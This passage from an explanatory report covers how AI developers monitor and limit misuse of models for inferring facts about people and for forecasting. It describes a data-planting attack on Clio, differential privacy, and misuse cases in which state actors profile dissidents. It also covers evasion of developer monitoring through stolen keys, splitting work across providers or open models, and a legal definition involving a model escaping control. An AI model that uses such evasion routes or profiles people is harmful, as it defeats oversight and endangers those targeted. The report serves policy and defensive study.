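Even the research version may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data, recovered the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. That share fell as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic replied that it was working on better filters and tighter access. An audit by Imperial College London failed to identify any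 real user, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published results.

Google's approach offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what is published. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ in a single conversation. For every set S of possible outputs, the method must satisfy

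P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is practically zero. If a report would mention kidney infections with a probability of 20% without one patient's chat, the probability with it is at most 33%. A reader who sees kidney infections in the report learns little about whether that patient's chat was in the data.

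*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines this guarantee with secure hardware, so that the company itself sees only aggregated results. *SHIP* (2026) extends the guarantee to more structured summaries. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google applied Urania to a study of how people use its image generator. The researchers could not view individual images or conversations.

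Differential privacy protects everyone in the data, including people who misuse the model. A stalker's conversation can barely change the output, so the output can't reveal the stalker. Developers can use the method to estimate what share of users ask a model to infer facts about other people, and whether that share is growing, but not to identify which accounts to close.

Outside researchers can now ask such questions too. Anthropic (2026) let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR run their own studies on Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work with serious consequences, most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial matters. None of the studies was about identifying people, but the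 method would allow such a study. Its results would need careful interpretation, because they depend on how the question is worded, and researchers who can't read the conversations can't easily spot errors. The results would also leave out much professional use, since Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers (companies that connect their own software to the model).

### What misuse reports have found

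Developers also publish accounts of the misuse they stop, which are the best public evidence that people use models for harmful inference outside experiments. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an Iranian unit that had Claude analyze hundreds of thousands of social media posts and then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In another case, an operation aligned with the Chinese government turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people it might recruit in Syria. It looked for signs that they had money trouble, were separated from their families or had lost faith in their cause.

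Lermen and colleagues could only list surveillance of dissidents as a possible misuse, but these cases show governments and their contractors using models to sort and profile people at scale. They don't show how often the profiles were right, and selecting an account to monitor is different from discovering its owner's name. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the Gulf platform against real targets.

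Attempts can also fail. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to identify the organizers of a petition in Mongolia. Another user asked who funded an X account that criticized China. The models returned only public information, which didn't identify the organizers or funders. A third user asked for a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether anyone had built the software.

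Reports like these can't measure how common misuse is, because Anthropic chooses its most notable and novel cases and OpenAI calls its own a limited snapshot. Even a full count would be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If the next year's figure were 1,600, misuse might have doubled, or detection might have improved. To tell which, a developer could have a fixed team of testers imitate misuse every few months and publish the share of the testers' accounts that it caught.

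Outsiders usually can't check the claims either. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported two covert influence operations but did not disclose how many accounts were involved or who was ultimately behind them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI also could not confirm some of the operators' boasts, and found that they had tried to take credit for other people's work.

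Each developer sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that the same people may use different models at different stages. For example, someone could summarize posts with one company's model and search for a matching name with another's. Sharing information helps, as when Anthropic found a political campaign of fake posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip.

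### Verified users and private copies

If a developer can't tell from a request whether the user is an analyst or a stalker, it can ask for other evidence. Under verified access, only people who have proved their identity or profession can use certain abilities. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

There is some evidence that such limits work. Only one case in Anthropic's September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. But the report covers only the misuse Anthropic detected, and criminals may not have needed a stronger model.

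Verification also can't show who is currently using an account. The same report describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Such requests appear to the developer to come from the legitimate customer. An employee of a verified company can also use its account to look up a former partner.

Verification is harder to apply to inference about people than to cyber security. A developer can withhold exploit-writing from most users without making the model much worse at other work, but inferring where someone lives draws on ordinary reading and general knowledge, which everyone needs. A narrower rule would be more practical. Users who prove that they control an account could ask what its posts reveal, while identifying many strangers at once would require a verified purpose. The drawback is that a journalist who investigates a government may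 have good reason not to give her name to a technology company.

None of these methods covers openly released models that people run on their own computers. The developer sees no requests, has no account to close and can't recall the model. In Staab and colleagues' test, an open model already inferred most personal attributes correctly. Strict monitoring of commercial models may also push determined abusers toward models they run themselves, so a fall in detected misuse doesn't prove that misuse has fallen. For open models, the useful controls are testing before release and detecting the effects of misuse afterward.

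### How much watching is justified?

In the base-rate example, reading every flagged request would expose about 1,000 innocent conversations for each abusive one. People discuss illnesses, divorces and disputes with employers in these conversations. Keeping long account histories improves detection, but hackers could steal the histories or a government could demand them, and either could use them for the kind of profiling that the monitoring is meant to prevent.

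The rule for safeguards under uncertainty is also a rough guide for monitoring. If one flag in 1,000 is correct, having a person read flagged conversations is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a correct flag is more than about 1,000 times the harm of reading one innocent conversation. At that rate, human review is easily justified for requests that could help a government compile a list of dissidents, but not for requests to guess a stranger's age.

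The case for automated checks of every request is fairly strong, since no person reads the requests. Human review should wait for further evidence, such as an account history with many different targets. This approach would still miss most people who pursue a single victim. Catching them through surveillance would require reading a vast number of ordinary conversations, so it would be better to train models not to name a private person who seems to be trying to stay anonymous.

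### Retesting abilities after release

A model that a developer tested in January may be more capable in June, even if its parameters haven't changed, because others have connected it to better search tools, private data or software that makes several copies check each other's work. Testers can measure this by repeating the test at regular intervals, with new questions each time so that the model can't rely on remembered answers.

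The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval to track how well AI forecasts events. It has three parts (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026): a leaderboard on which every major model gets the same prompt, tournaments for forecasting programs (bots) built by outside developers, and human baselines from the site's community and selected professionals, called Pro Forecasters. Because people and programs answer the same questions, comparing their scores helps avoid mistaking a season of easy questions for progress in AI.

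In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI systems could pass the Metaculus community's accuracy by April 2026 and the Pros' by mid-2027. The first date was too early for models with the standard prompt, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes in May as approaching the community's accuracy but far from the Pros'. On the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest model score, 19.54, compared with 22.38 and 36.00 for what appear to be the community and the Pros. The leaderboard does not include Gemini 3.1, the leading model in May.

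Bots with extra software improved much faster. A team of the best bots has faced a team of Pros in five tournaments. These are the results of the two most recent:

| Tournament | Questions | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was roughly 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, and −1.25 means it was about 99%. The spring result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. It came a year before the bots were projected to pass the Pros, but it doesn't show that they have passed them. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

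AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the competing firms, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. The Cup results therefore suggest that the second projection may turn out to be too cautious, but they don't settle the question.

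The gap between the leaderboard and the tournaments matters most for monitoring. In earlier seasons, at least one of Metaculus' own bots, which use the standard prompt, always finished in the top ten. In spring 2026 none did, and only one made the top 20 of 173 bots. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers after the previous tournament and concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, the software around it makes a much larger difference. A model developer who tests only the model without this software will therefore underestimate what customers can do with it.

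Testing specialized systems may also give early warning of what general models will be able to do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind specialized systems at forecasting. If so, the best specialized system today shows roughly what any subscriber to a general model will be able to do in six months. The warning may be short, though, because the first four tournaments showed no clear improvement against the Pros, and then most of the gap closed before the next comparison.

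A similar series of tests could track how well models infer facts about people from their posts. Every few months, testers would invent fictional people, write posts for them and let outside teams enter their own systems. The organizers should publish the scores but not the winning methods, which would help stalkers as much as researchers. Regular tests matter more here than in forecasting, because each improvement also lets models infer more from posts people have already written.

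### Looking for effects in markets and on people

Exchanges and regulators can see orders and trades, but not the prompts behind them. Through market surveillance, they can detect manipulation whether a person or a program is responsible, but they can't easily tell whether a trader had a good forecast or was lucky.

Forecasting firms say they already affect markets a little. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that customers of one firm, Mantic, use its forecasts when they trade, according to its co-founder. A founder of another firm, Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary bettors. Preseen's other founder turned $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. This shows what is possible, but it is one of the best returns in the site's history, so it is almost no evidence of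 how the typical user does. Data on all accounts would be far more useful. An exchange could report each month how much of the profit goes to automated accounts and how much ordinary bettors lose.

Regulators could also look for signs that many traders rely on the same model. If a hundred accounts buy the same stock within a minute, they may be using the same model or may have read the same news. Outages help to distinguish these explanations, as in Cheng and colleagues' study. If trades become less alike whenever one provider's service fails, its model probably contributed to the similarity. Regulators would need accurate outage records, which they could require from providers.

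Harm to people is harder to trace. Someone who loses her job after an anonymous post may never learn how her employer identified her, or whether a model was involved. A useful incident report would record what the person had tried to hide, which texts were available, whether the identification was correct, and any evidence that someone had used a model. Reports would undercount the harm, because many victims would never know what had happened or would not want further attention. Even so, a few well-documented cases would show whether the harm comes mostly from governments, companies or individuals, which developers' own reports can't establish.

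### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for the largest ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These incidents can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights such as privacy, so identifying anonymous people on a large scale could qualify. But the voluntary code that most large developers follow does not include financial forecasting or inference about people among the four risks they must always assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

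The act also bans using only a person's profile or personality traits to assess the risk that they will commit a crime. The ban applies to anyone who uses a system for that purpose, however accurate its predictions are.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The California law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyber attack or serious crime by a model acting largely on its own, or a model that escapes control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A model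 could therefore identify thousands of anonymous people or help cause a market crash without triggering a report.

Financial rules apply to prediction only once someone trades on it. In the European Union, firms that use trading algorithms must test and control them, and exchanges and brokers must report suspicious orders. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, has reminded its members that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The Financial Stability Board's draft advice is not binding. These measures cover financial firms rather than model developers, and none of them requires anyone to report that a model has become good at forecasting. Under EU law, estimates based on public information are not in themselves inside information, so an investor who correctly infers from job advertisements and news reports that Halden Medical will close a factory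 may trade on that inference.

Inference about people falls mainly under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers profiling, which it defines to include automated analysis or prediction of a person's health, economic situation, interests or location. A company needs a legal basis to infer these facts, even if every source is public. The regulation does not cover purely personal or household activity, and it gives the model's developer no general duty to look for customers who break it. None of these reporting duties apply to a stalker who runs an open model at home, although harassment laws still apply to what he does with the answer.
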